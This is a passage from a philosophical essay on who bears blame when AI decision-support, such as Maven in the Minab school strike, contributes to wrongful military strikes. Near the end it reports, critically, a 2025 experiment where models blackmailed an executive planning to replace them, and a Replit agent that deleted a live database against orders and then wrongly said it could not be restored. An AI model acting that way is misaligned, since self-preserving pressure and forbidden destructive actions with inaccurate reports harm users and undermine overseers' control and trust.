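It is also hard to say how much difference AI made. O'Connor recalls the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Planners using the same database in 2026, but without Maven, could have made the same mistake about the school. Their target list would probably have been shorter, but a supposed naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard might well have been on it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties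 often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what militaries already do. This seems the most defensible view of Maven's part in the strike, at least until the Pentagon publishes more.

### Time pressure

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is a rate of strikes, not a review time. Staff had assessed and approved the targets over a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express. The average time available for each target is

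(number of review teams × hours worked) ÷ number of targets.

One team that worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets would have about 86 seconds for each, which may not be enough to find a recent photograph. Twenty teams splitting the same targets over 72 hours would have about 86 minutes for each, which is ample time to look at one. Nobody outside the military can tell which figure is closer to the actual time without knowing how many teams there were.

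The officials said that preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, and that with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The work includes deciding how each target serves the aims of the operation, which is a separate question from whether the database still describes the building correctly. In principle, the staff could have used the hours they saved for checking. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the officials said this order left less time to finalise targets. The people who gave the order could have chosen a smaller attack on the first day, so they had a kind of control that the reviewers lacked.

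Extreme time pressure can remove a decider's control altogether. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must engage 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds. The gun fires only while an operator holds down a button. She is "in the loop", meaning that the gun needs her explicit approval, but she has five thousandths of a second for each target. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for those strikes in a way that would justify holding her liable for mistakes. He adds that a military might find her useful as someone to blame in its place, which he calls exploitative. She closely resembles the head of AI decisions whom the company hired to take the blame, except that she may not have agreed to it.

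MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* describes an imagined commander whose chatbot recommends firing at a truck that is about to disappear between two compounds. The chatbot reports that none of the nearby buildings is civilian, but adds that nobody has yet confirmed this. She knows exactly which check is missing, and she can let the truck go. If she fires, she knowingly risks other people's lives, and she needs a military reason good enough to justify it. She has little time to decide, but time pressure is not always an excuse. The Centcom reviewers of the Minab site had much more time, but apparently no such warning.

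Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed, and should decide now which judgments must remain human. The argument is convincing for very fast decisions, but it applies less clearly to a school that had stood in the same place for years, because analysts could have checked the record for that site at any time before the war.

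### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These people sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They also missed events that the computer failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people who had no computer. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have made a similar omission, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well.

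A calculation shows how much such a belief can matter. Suppose 2 percent of records are stale, and a reviewer thinks that the software flags nine stale records in ten and never raises a false alarm. When no flag appears, she will put the chance that the record is stale at

(0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2 percent. If the software does not in fact look for stale records, the chance is still 2 percent, ten times what she believes. With the earlier model's numbers, she will think that a check costing 4 prevents a harm of only about 1, when it really prevents 10, and she will skip it. She can be conscientious, and reason correctly from what she believes, and still approve the strike.

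People's trust in AI advice varied with their experience and knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make some officers trust a system more than they should.

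That experiment is now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have changed so much since. It also tested ordinary adults, whose mistakes hurt nobody and who had no superior demanding a thousand targets. Trained officers might be more careful, though experience with real weapons gives some reason to doubt it. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, thought that crews had trusted its automation uncritically. Newer systems may increase such trust. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told MIT Technology Review that machine-learning tools appear more competent across more tasks, so people may hand more decisions to them.

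Automation bias affects both conditions for culpability, knowledge and control. It leaves the decider ignorant of errors that a check would have revealed. It may also weaken what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, because someone who approves everything the software doesn't flag is no longer responding to reasons to refuse. But the bias is foreseeable, unlike the fit that left Duff's driver unconscious. Psychologists have described it for decades, so a commander can prepare for it, and an army that trains its officers badly has less excuse than the officers do.

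In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions.

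If the officers were right, they were in a different position from the reviewers at Centcom. At Minab the false classification came from a human record, and the staff seem to have been confident in it. In Gaza the software would have produced the classification, and the people using it would have known how often it failed. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. An officer wouldn't know which ones, but he would know that checking the person's sex could catch very few of these errors. He would then be more than negligent, because he would have foreseen the danger and gone ahead. But if the army's description is accurate, analysts had an independent means of checking, and responsibility depends on whether they used it.

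### When the advice may be better than the decider

An officer who suspects that a record is out of date can request a new photograph. Her choice is harder when the system is better than she is at making the decision. Overriding it may be reckless with the lives that depend on her, but if she follows it without understanding the basis for its advice, she has hardly exercised any judgment.

Simpson takes his example from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game shocked expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and later commentary suggested that the move had won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to show it too. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town, where commanders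 would normally send soldiers on foot because enemy infantry can easily destroy tanks at close range. The system may have evidence that almost no enemy infantry are nearby and that a tank could dislodge the enemy from positions covering an important bridge, but the commander may see only the recommendation.

Suppose that in choices between two options the system is right 95 percent of the time and the commander 80 percent, and that their errors are independent. On average they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those and the commander in 4. She will be right 80 percent of the time if she overrides the system whenever they disagree, and 95 percent if she never does, though then her opinion makes no difference. To do better than 95 percent, she needs some sign that distinguishes the 4 cases where she is right from the 19 where the system is. Her confidence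 won't help if she is equally confident in both groups.

Simpson thinks a commander can usually judge a surprising recommendation only by the system's general reliability, because the recommendation conflicts with the accepted principles she would otherwise use to assess it. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who test and authorise the system. He concludes that she is not to blame for a bad outcome if she used the system as her guidance directed, and that responsibility moves to the individuals or institutions that approved the system and regulate its use. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations, and accepts that she would also lose any claim to praise. If the military knows that the system achieves better results with less risk, she even has a duty to comply, which makes her role similar to that of the person who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

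This argument is weakest on how the military could know that the system is better. AlphaGo learned from an enormous number of games with fixed rules and a clear result. War lacks both, and Simpson himself says that training cannot reproduce a real enemy, who will adapt. The 95 percent figure might therefore come from conditions that no longer hold. The system's objective matters too. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. A military system designed to maximise the number of important targets destroyed could do that very well without advancing the commander's war aims. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had confused speed and scale with military victory.

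A system can also detect more than a person in one respect and less in another. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi relates that a farm worker named Barakat lost an arm and his two friends died. Barakat said they had been driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection gave the commander a reason to believe that there was a vehicle, but much less reason to believe anything about who was inside.

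The recommendation to strike the Minab site depended on an ordinary claim about a building, which a person could have tested against a recent image. A commander might reasonably defer to a system on which of two naval bases to strike first and still insist on knowing whether both are naval bases. The dilemma remains, because in a battle much of the evidence may come through the system itself. But a commander can't excuse a mistake about a school by pointing out that the system is good at strategy.

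Simpson considers the objection that a patient may refuse a machine's better medical recommendation because she wants an explanation. He replies that the patient is choosing a risk for herself, whereas a commander imposes risks on soldiers who must obey. Professional soldiers accepted those risks when they enlisted, but the people near a target did not, so they have an even stronger claim to protection. Simpson holds that autonomous weapons must expose non-combatants to less risk than a military without them would, and to as little as is technologically feasible. He applies the same account of responsibility to decision-support systems. If Maven should meet that standard too, there is a reason to blame the people who authorised the earlier version, because Palantir was able to add a function for re-examining old intelligence within months of the strike.

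Simpson's argument also excuses the commander only if she used the system as directed. Some Centcom staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to perform. If their guidance stated this, they were misusing the software and Simpson's argument doesn't excuse them. If it didn't, more of the fault lies with whoever put Maven into service without telling its users what they still had to check themselves.

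## The argument that nobody is left to blame

After the Minab strike, almost everyone involved could point to someone or something else. Palantir pointed to the government's data, and reviewers could point to the database and analysts to their backlog. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes a similar pattern among people who build and use AI systems. Designers say they built only an early framework, quality controllers say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted by itself. Often at least one of these excuses is false, but two philosophers have argued that with sufficiently advanced machines they could all be true, which would leave a responsibility gap.

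### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) treats the knowledge condition as part of the control condition. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody told you to expect that.

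Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower with a lift system that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it. Engineers can't read what a neural network has learned, and can only test how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must also make some errors to improve. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this failure, and Matthias concludes that neither is responsible for it.

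Matthias thinks an expert often cannot supervise the machine, because it has information that the expert lacks or works too fast to follow. One of his examples is a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every result, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must either blame people for things they could not control or find some way to deal with the responsibility gap.

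The argument's premise, that nobody could predict a particular failure, doesn't establish its conclusion, that nobody knew enough to be responsible. Matthias dismisses statistics such as 97 percent of lifts performing almost perfectly, because they don't guarantee that a given lift will work. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as statistics. A haulier who knows that his lorries' brakes fail once in a thousand trips can't predict which trip will end in a crash, but he is plainly to blame when one does. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

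### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow holds that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

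Sparrow then looks for the responsible person. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deployed it accepted the risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience and makes its own choices, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He thinks the machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. So either nobody is held responsible for the soldiers' deaths, or the officer is held responsible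 for something he did not control. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that a child's act can leave nobody fully responsible. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, their parents presumably could not have foreseen it. But Simpson and Müller think child soldiers are different. Joseph Kony is responsible for the killings committed by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Likewise, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is negligent.

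This reply seems right, and it weakens Sparrow's case for excusing the commander. If a weapon is too incompetent to trust, that is a reason to blame the person who sent it. Sparrow could answer that his aircraft might be more reliable than any child, and its atrocity so unlikely that no sensible officer would have expected it. The officer might then be innocent, but his excuse would be that he took a reasonable risk, not that the machine acted independently.

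### Which premises apply to advice

Sparrow thinks his dilemma will not arise for some time if a human has to approve every attack. He expects armies to abandon this requirement eventually, because battles will become too fast for human approval and enemies will try to cut the link between the operator and the weapon. He also describes a case close to AI advice, in which a fighter pilot sees moving icons that a computer has labelled as friends or foes, and destroys one of them. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label was wrong. He does not answer, but says it remains crucial to ask who is responsible for the decisions behind the label.

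The machine's independence does not excuse the pilot or the general with his forty targets, because nothing happens until they act. They also see the system's output before they decide, so they don't need to predict it. An officer who launches an autonomous aircraft may learn only afterwards what it attacked. The main premises used to excuse commanders of autonomous weapons therefore do not apply to advice.

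Matthias's point about supervision does apply. The general can see that an entry is labelled "barracks", but he can't see whether the label is correct. An army also has most reason to buy a system that works out things its own staff could not, and the staff are least able to check that kind of advice. But the cancer program was for places with no pathologist, whereas Centcom had imagery specialists who could have seen the school in a recent photograph. If an expert is available and nobody asks her, someone may be to blame for the failure to check.

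The developer has much the same excuse whether its system acts or advises, and that excuse depends on what the developer told its customers about the system's limits.

Sparrow's condition for a just war doesn't depend on machines, so it applies to Minab regardless of how the school became a target. But he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects to methods of fighting that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person. A single strike can't establish that a method has this effect, but a practice of approving targets faster than anyone could check them might.

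If AI advice creates a responsibility gap, then, it is mainly because the decider could not have known that the advice was wrong.

### Four kinds of gap

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, which Longo summarises. The table illustrates each with an invented example from command.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
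| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A commander checks a building against a recent photograph, but civilians have since taken shelter there, and the system fails to detect them because of a fault that careful testing did not reveal. |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to others | A colonel can tell a bereaved father that the system gave his house a score of 0.91, but not why. |
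| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A defence minister refuses to tell parliament how the army selects its targets, because the supplier considers the method a trade secret. |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Analysts assume that the software flags old records, the engineers assume that the analysts look for them, and nobody does. |

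Closing one gap may leave the others open. A better explanation of the score would help the colonel answer the father, but it would not make anyone culpable for the strike. If the Pentagon published its findings on Minab, it would do much to close the public accountability gap there, because official secrecy, not the software, causes that gap. The active responsibility gap is the most urgent of the four, because people can still close it before anyone dies.

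Longo adds that a nominal supervisor does not close these gaps. To oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The general had very little of that information.

### Many hands

It can also be hard to tell who is to blame when no learning machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Philip Pettit later described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think both conclusions are hasty.

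Blame for military targeting decisions was hard to assign before AI, and an AI system gives everyone involved something else to blame. Longo cites an analysis by Merel Ekelhof, which found that even without autonomous weapons, no single person has full control at any stage between finding a target and assessing the damage.

Some logicians and computer scientists have given the problem an exact form. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from the control condition as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated it. They interpret "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person had some action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Suppose that n people act at the same time, and that H is 1 if their actions together cause the harm and 0 if they do not. Person i is responsible if

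The harm occurred, and one of the people involved could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

Suppose three reviewers all vote for a proposed strike, and the target turns out to be a school. Who is responsible depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | What one reviewer could have done alone | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | Vote no, but the other two could still approve the strike | Nobody |
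| Each reviewer has a veto | Vote no and stop the strike | All three |
| One reviewer decides and the others advise | Only the one who decides could stop it | The one who decides |

If the majority decides and the vote is two to one for the strike, either of the two who voted yes would have saved the school by voting no, given how the others voted. Yet under this strict definition neither is responsible, because all three voted at once and neither could have been sure of stopping the strike. Few people would accept this as an account of moral blame. But the definition does capture the complaint "It would have happened anyway" well, and a committee member can often make that complaint truthfully.

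When everyone has a veto, nobody can make that complaint, but each person can still blame the others. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and connect it with the bystander effect, in which each witness leaves it to someone else to help. Diffusion can affect safety as well as blame. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 40 percent chance of recognising the school and voting no. One reviewer deciding alone would save the school 40 percent of the time, a majority vote would save it 35 percent of the time, and giving all three a veto would save it 78 percent of the time. But if the reviewers rely on each other and look less carefully, and each one's chance falls to 15 percent, three vetoes would save the school only 39 percent of the time, slightly less often than one careful reviewer.

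Vetoes also leave a responsibility gap when a group fails to act. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) analyse the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles, which requires the president to give an order and two officers to then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the president fails to order a retaliatory strike, nobody is responsible, because he could not guarantee that both officers would obey. Jiang and Naumov find a similar gap in American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both the governor and a clemency board support him. If both refuse and the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved him alone.

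One remedy is for people to decide in a known order, so that each knows what the earlier ones did. This does not always work. Suppose the three reviewers vote in turn and the majority decides. If the first two vote yes, the third can't stop the strike. Neither of the first two could have been sure of stopping it either, because those still to vote might have approved it.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest looking for someone responsible for the gap itself. In this vote, either of the first two reviewers could have voted no, and a later colleague could then have stopped the strike. So although neither is responsible for the strike under the original definition, both are responsible for the fact that nobody is. They prove that if each of n people acts once in a fixed order, someone must be responsible for the harm at the nth level or lower.

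Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to someone, that person is responsible, but if the chair forgot to assign it, the chair is. Applied to Minab, this suggests that if it was nobody's job to check the age of the records, an inquiry should ask whose job it was to assign that task.

### A single decider

Several mathematical results seem to support putting one person in charge as the simplest way to avoid both gaps and diffusion. Naumov and Tao study decisions with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that a procedure for making such decisions avoids every gap only if, however the decision unfolds, someone at some point has the power to secure either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that any procedure that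 rules out diffusion must also be an elected dictatorship.

An elected dictator can be hard to recognise. Naumov and Tao imagine a university dean who wants to avoid an unpopular decision and passes it to a committee of three, which decides by majority. No committee member is responsible for the outcome, but the dean is, because he could have decided either way himself. A commander who sends a doubtful target to a review board and accepts its vote is in the same position.

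Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a different test. A person must have contributed causally to the outcome and must have had an alternative that made such a contribution less likely. The alternative need not guarantee a better result. By this test, all three reviewers would be responsible under majority rule, since each yes vote helped make up the majority and each reviewer could have voted no. Whether the voting example contains a responsibility gap therefore depends on how much power we think responsibility requires.

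This test still allows gaps, but Braham and van Hees also discuss fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a committee has to choose between two specialists in social choice theory, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is tied and the chair picks Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, and the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man. Only the chair is responsible for both. Similarly, in an air campaign, one officer may be responsible for a strike's timing and another for the size of the warhead.

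Braham and van Hees show that, within a large class of procedures, a procedure can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, a single person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. In their proof, they consider only the responsibility of individuals, and ignore offices and the influence people have on one another. They also assume that everyone is minimally autonomous, knows the relevant facts, and has only reasonable alternatives.

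These results don't show that armies or companies should put one person in charge. Fragmentation can be fair, since it often just means that people answer for what they did. A single decider also means that only one person checks the decision, and in the example above three attentive reviewers with vetoes saved the school almost twice as often. Jiang and Naumov caution that the earlier results hold only for the kinds of procedure those papers studied, and that many other procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion. The assumption about knowledge is the most problematic one when the results are applied to AI advice.

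### When the decider could not have known

Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, hiding their lengths, and Bob picks one. If he picks the wrong one, he could have avoided the result by picking the other, but it seems absurd to blame him because he couldn't tell them apart. Naumov and Tao conclude that a person is responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it and knew which action would do so.

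The general is in Bob's position if the false entry looks exactly like the thirty-nine true ones. He has complete authority over the list and could save the clinic by crossing out the right line, but he doesn't know which line it is. Appointing a single decider closed the responsibility gap that majority voting left, but the gap returns when the decider can't tell which entry is false.

Unlike Bob, who has to pick a straw, the general can refuse the entire list, and he knows that this would save any clinic on it. He is therefore responsible after all under the formal definition, and so is almost anyone who could have turned down an AI system's advice. The definition is too broad. If the other thirty-nine targets are missile launchers about to fire on a city, refusing the list could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. Braham and van Hees require a reasonable alternative for this sort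 of reason, but their model assumes that every alternative is reasonable. In practice, a court or an inquiry would have to decide whether the general could reasonably have refused, which depends on how urgent the targets were and how often such lists are wrong.

Temporary ignorance is a weaker excuse. Naumov and Tao describe someone who won't know what to do at first but knows that she will later be able to secure the right result. They regard her as responsible if she then fails to do it. A commander may be unable to judge a recommendation at midnight but know that a drone will photograph the building at dawn. If the target can wait, she can't excuse a midnight strike by saying that she didn't know enough at the time.

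### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

In the most developed reply to Sparrow, Simpson and Müller accept that some harms are nobody's fault but deny that this makes them unacceptable. They compare a weapon to a bridge. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths. The standard of reliability a system must meet, which they call its tolerance level, separates harms that are someone's fault from harms that are not.

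For some systems, investigators can't tell from a single failure whether the standard was met. Simpson and Müller give the example of an antimalarial drug that may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. Investigators would have to look at how often hallucinations occur among all the patients who take it. The manufacturer may still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, even if nobody is to blame.

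The same reasoning could apply to AI target lists. Suppose a government decided that one wrong strike in a thousand was acceptable because human planners without AI had done worse. Over the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, this would allow thirteen or fourteen wrong strikes for which nobody was to blame, provided the government had set the standard honestly and measured whether the system met it. Even then, a record that has been wrong for ten years is very different from a once-in-300-years flood, because analysts could have foreseen such an error and a photograph would have been an easy precaution.

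Simpson and Müller also hold that a lower total of deaths is not enough. They discuss a population of 20 million in which each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so that forty deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves twenty expected deaths. Another leaves eleven, but makes a million people five times more likely to die than before. The second policy seems unjust to that million. AI advice could similarly reduce wrongful strikes overall while making them more common near former military sites, where the records are most likely to be out of date. Families living there could then reasonably object to the system, however good its average was.

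In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that someone can be morally responsible because he is in command, even when a subordinate or a machine carries out the act. His argument is even stronger when the machine only advises, since the commander then approves each target himself. But a commander can control whether a missile hits a building without knowing what the building is. Himmelreich's argument therefore answers the excuse that the commander lacked control, but not the more important excuse that he lacked knowledge.

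Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility comes in several forms, so one may be available when another is missing, and that our practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology. He is right that a general who does not deserve blame may still have to explain himself to the families. This may be enough for some families, but others will still want someone to blame. A gap in culpability therefore need not leave them with nothing. Tigard's argument does not close that gap, however, and it could do harm if people treated the duty to explain as a confession.

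Peter Königs is more sceptical that responsibility gaps matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks those who worry about them to say exactly when they occur and what is bad about them. He rejects the claim that they have terrible consequences and Sparrow's claim that they make a war unjust. He may well be right about the consequences where an insurance scheme compensates victims and a regulator fines careless suppliers. But in the earlier model of checking, people who expect to bear none of the harm have no selfish reason to check, so a gap in blame is harmless only if something else keeps them careful.

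Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that a harm is either blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or the fault of someone who can be blamed, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the problem is instead a "control gap", in which a machine lacks the control needed to keep its risks acceptable. This fits the unconnected record systems behind the Minab strike quite well, and it directs attention to repairs.

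It is less convincing when many people each made a small mistake. Suppose that 157 people died because an analyst put off an update, an engineer left out a warning, and an official cut one post too many. Each of the three deserves a reprimand. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could say that all the deserved blame has then been assigned. The families might accept this and still feel that the total is far too little for what happened to them. The hardest question in this debate is probably whether that feeling shows that some blame is missing, or only that ordinary faults can have terrible results.

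Other philosophers welcome some gaps. John Danaher, who earlier warned about the retribution gap, argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people often face choices in which every option does some wrong. They can deceive themselves about this, bear the burden of choosing, or hand the choice to someone else, who then bears it. A machine could make the choice without suffering. A commander with one relief convoy and two starving towns might be glad of this. But AI advice helps her much less, because she still has to sign the order. If she tells herself that the system chose, she is using another strategy on Danaher's list, self-deception. The strike on the school also involved no such dilemma, since nobody had a reason to destroy it.

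Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argue more broadly in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if the choice was not tragic and it never troubles him. This gives us some reason to prefer automated decisions where the risk of wrongdoing is high. A young officer who approves hundreds of targets might be better off if an error were not his fault. But that would not help the people living near those targets, and it may do them great harm if it makes him less careful.

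## Whether a machine can bear blame

If the general had no way of telling that the supposed barracks was a clinic, and the engineers had tested their software properly, the families might blame the system that drew up the list. That would close the responsibility gap if the system can deserve blame. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that wanting to close the gap doesn't prove that it can. A hurricane that destroys a town isn't at fault just because nobody else is.

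List thinks we can hold an agent responsible if it can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs, and controls its choice. The information and control requirements are close to the usual conditions for culpability, and a targeting system might meet the information requirement better than the general it advises, since it has processed all the records. Philosophers disagree more about the moral judgment requirement. They also disagree about two requirements that List leaves out: that the agent lasts long enough to answer for what it did, and that it can feel something or has something to lose.

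### The conditions applied to present systems

Many decision-support systems plainly don't grasp moral reasons. Software that scores employees treats sick leave as a number, and nothing in it represents why it might be unfair to dismiss someone for being ill. Chatbots are harder to judge. If you ask one whether an army may bomb a clinic, it will usually give much the same answer and reasons as a military lawyer. Sceptics think it only reproduces patterns in what people have written about morality. List thinks the right judgments and responses are enough, whatever machinery produces them.

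Changing the description of a case partly tests whether a system responds to moral reasons. If it spares a building labelled "clinic" but recommends striking the same building when the description mentions only doctors and patients, it is responding to the word rather than to the reason for sparing clinics. People fail such tests too, so a few failures don't prove that a system can't respond to reasons.

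To bear blame, an agent must also be able to act on moral reasons. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, whereas Kantian philosophers use the word for an agent that governs itself by principles it has thought about and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that confusing the two senses draws attention away from the people who set a system's objectives and permissions.

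A common way to make Kant's requirement more precise is to ask whether a machine could evaluate and revise the programming that guides it. Developers normally fix a model's settings before customers use it, which counts against present systems. But people don't choose the values they grow up with either, and as adults they revise them only in part. A chatbot can also criticise and change its own draft. The dispute is over whether this revises its standards or only applies the ones it acquired in training.

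A more practical difficulty is identifying what to blame. The supplier may have been running a thousand copies of the model on the general's evening, and may have replaced them all before an inquiry opened. The families would have to decide whether to blame the copy that processed the list, the model that all the copies shared, or the product, which keeps its name through every update. A government could solve part of the problem with a register that gave each AI system a lasting legal identity, much as a company remains the same company after all its original staff have left. But registration would not show that the new version deserves blame for what the old one did.

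Sparrow ruled out blaming the machine because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. List disagrees because he thinks consciousness matters to whether an agent has moral rights, but not to whether it is responsible. He also thinks the computers of 2021 were almost certainly not conscious, because they lacked the highly integrated processing found in the mammalian cortex. That conclusion relies on a contested theory of consciousness, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would settle the question.

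A system that feels nothing might still have something to lose, such as a licence to operate. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models placed in a fictional office sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. An agent with something to lose might well behave like this, but the models may only have been continuing a familiar kind of story. In practice, an army unhappy with its targeting system would retrain it or switch it off. Either might prevent another strike on a clinic, but both belong to what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we manage something rather than reason with it.

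### Apologies from a model

In 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Jason Lemkin, the software investor testing it, had told it not to touch live data. It then told him that he could not restore the records, but he did. Medsker and Virmani call the agent's statement a lie. But lying requires believing that what you say is false, and the agent may just have produced a wrong answer.

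The agent also described its action as a catastrophic error of judgment. A person who said this would be starting to answer for what he had done, and we would expect him to explain how it happened, recognise that it was wrong, and do something about it. The agent's statement is doubtful on each count. A language model composes an account of its conduct the same way it composes other text, and the account may not match the process that led to the action. Medsker and Virmani therefore recommend logging each action, and the data behind it, as it happens. Chatbots also often apologise for a correct answer if the user insists that it was wrong, and an apology that the system would have made anyway is poor evidence that it has recognised a mistake. Finally, an agent that promises to be more careful may start its next session with no record of the promise.

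Replit's chief executive also apologised, and announced that the company would separate test data from live data and improve data recovery. Although he had not deleted anything, his apology counted as answering for the deletion because he had the power to make another one less likely.

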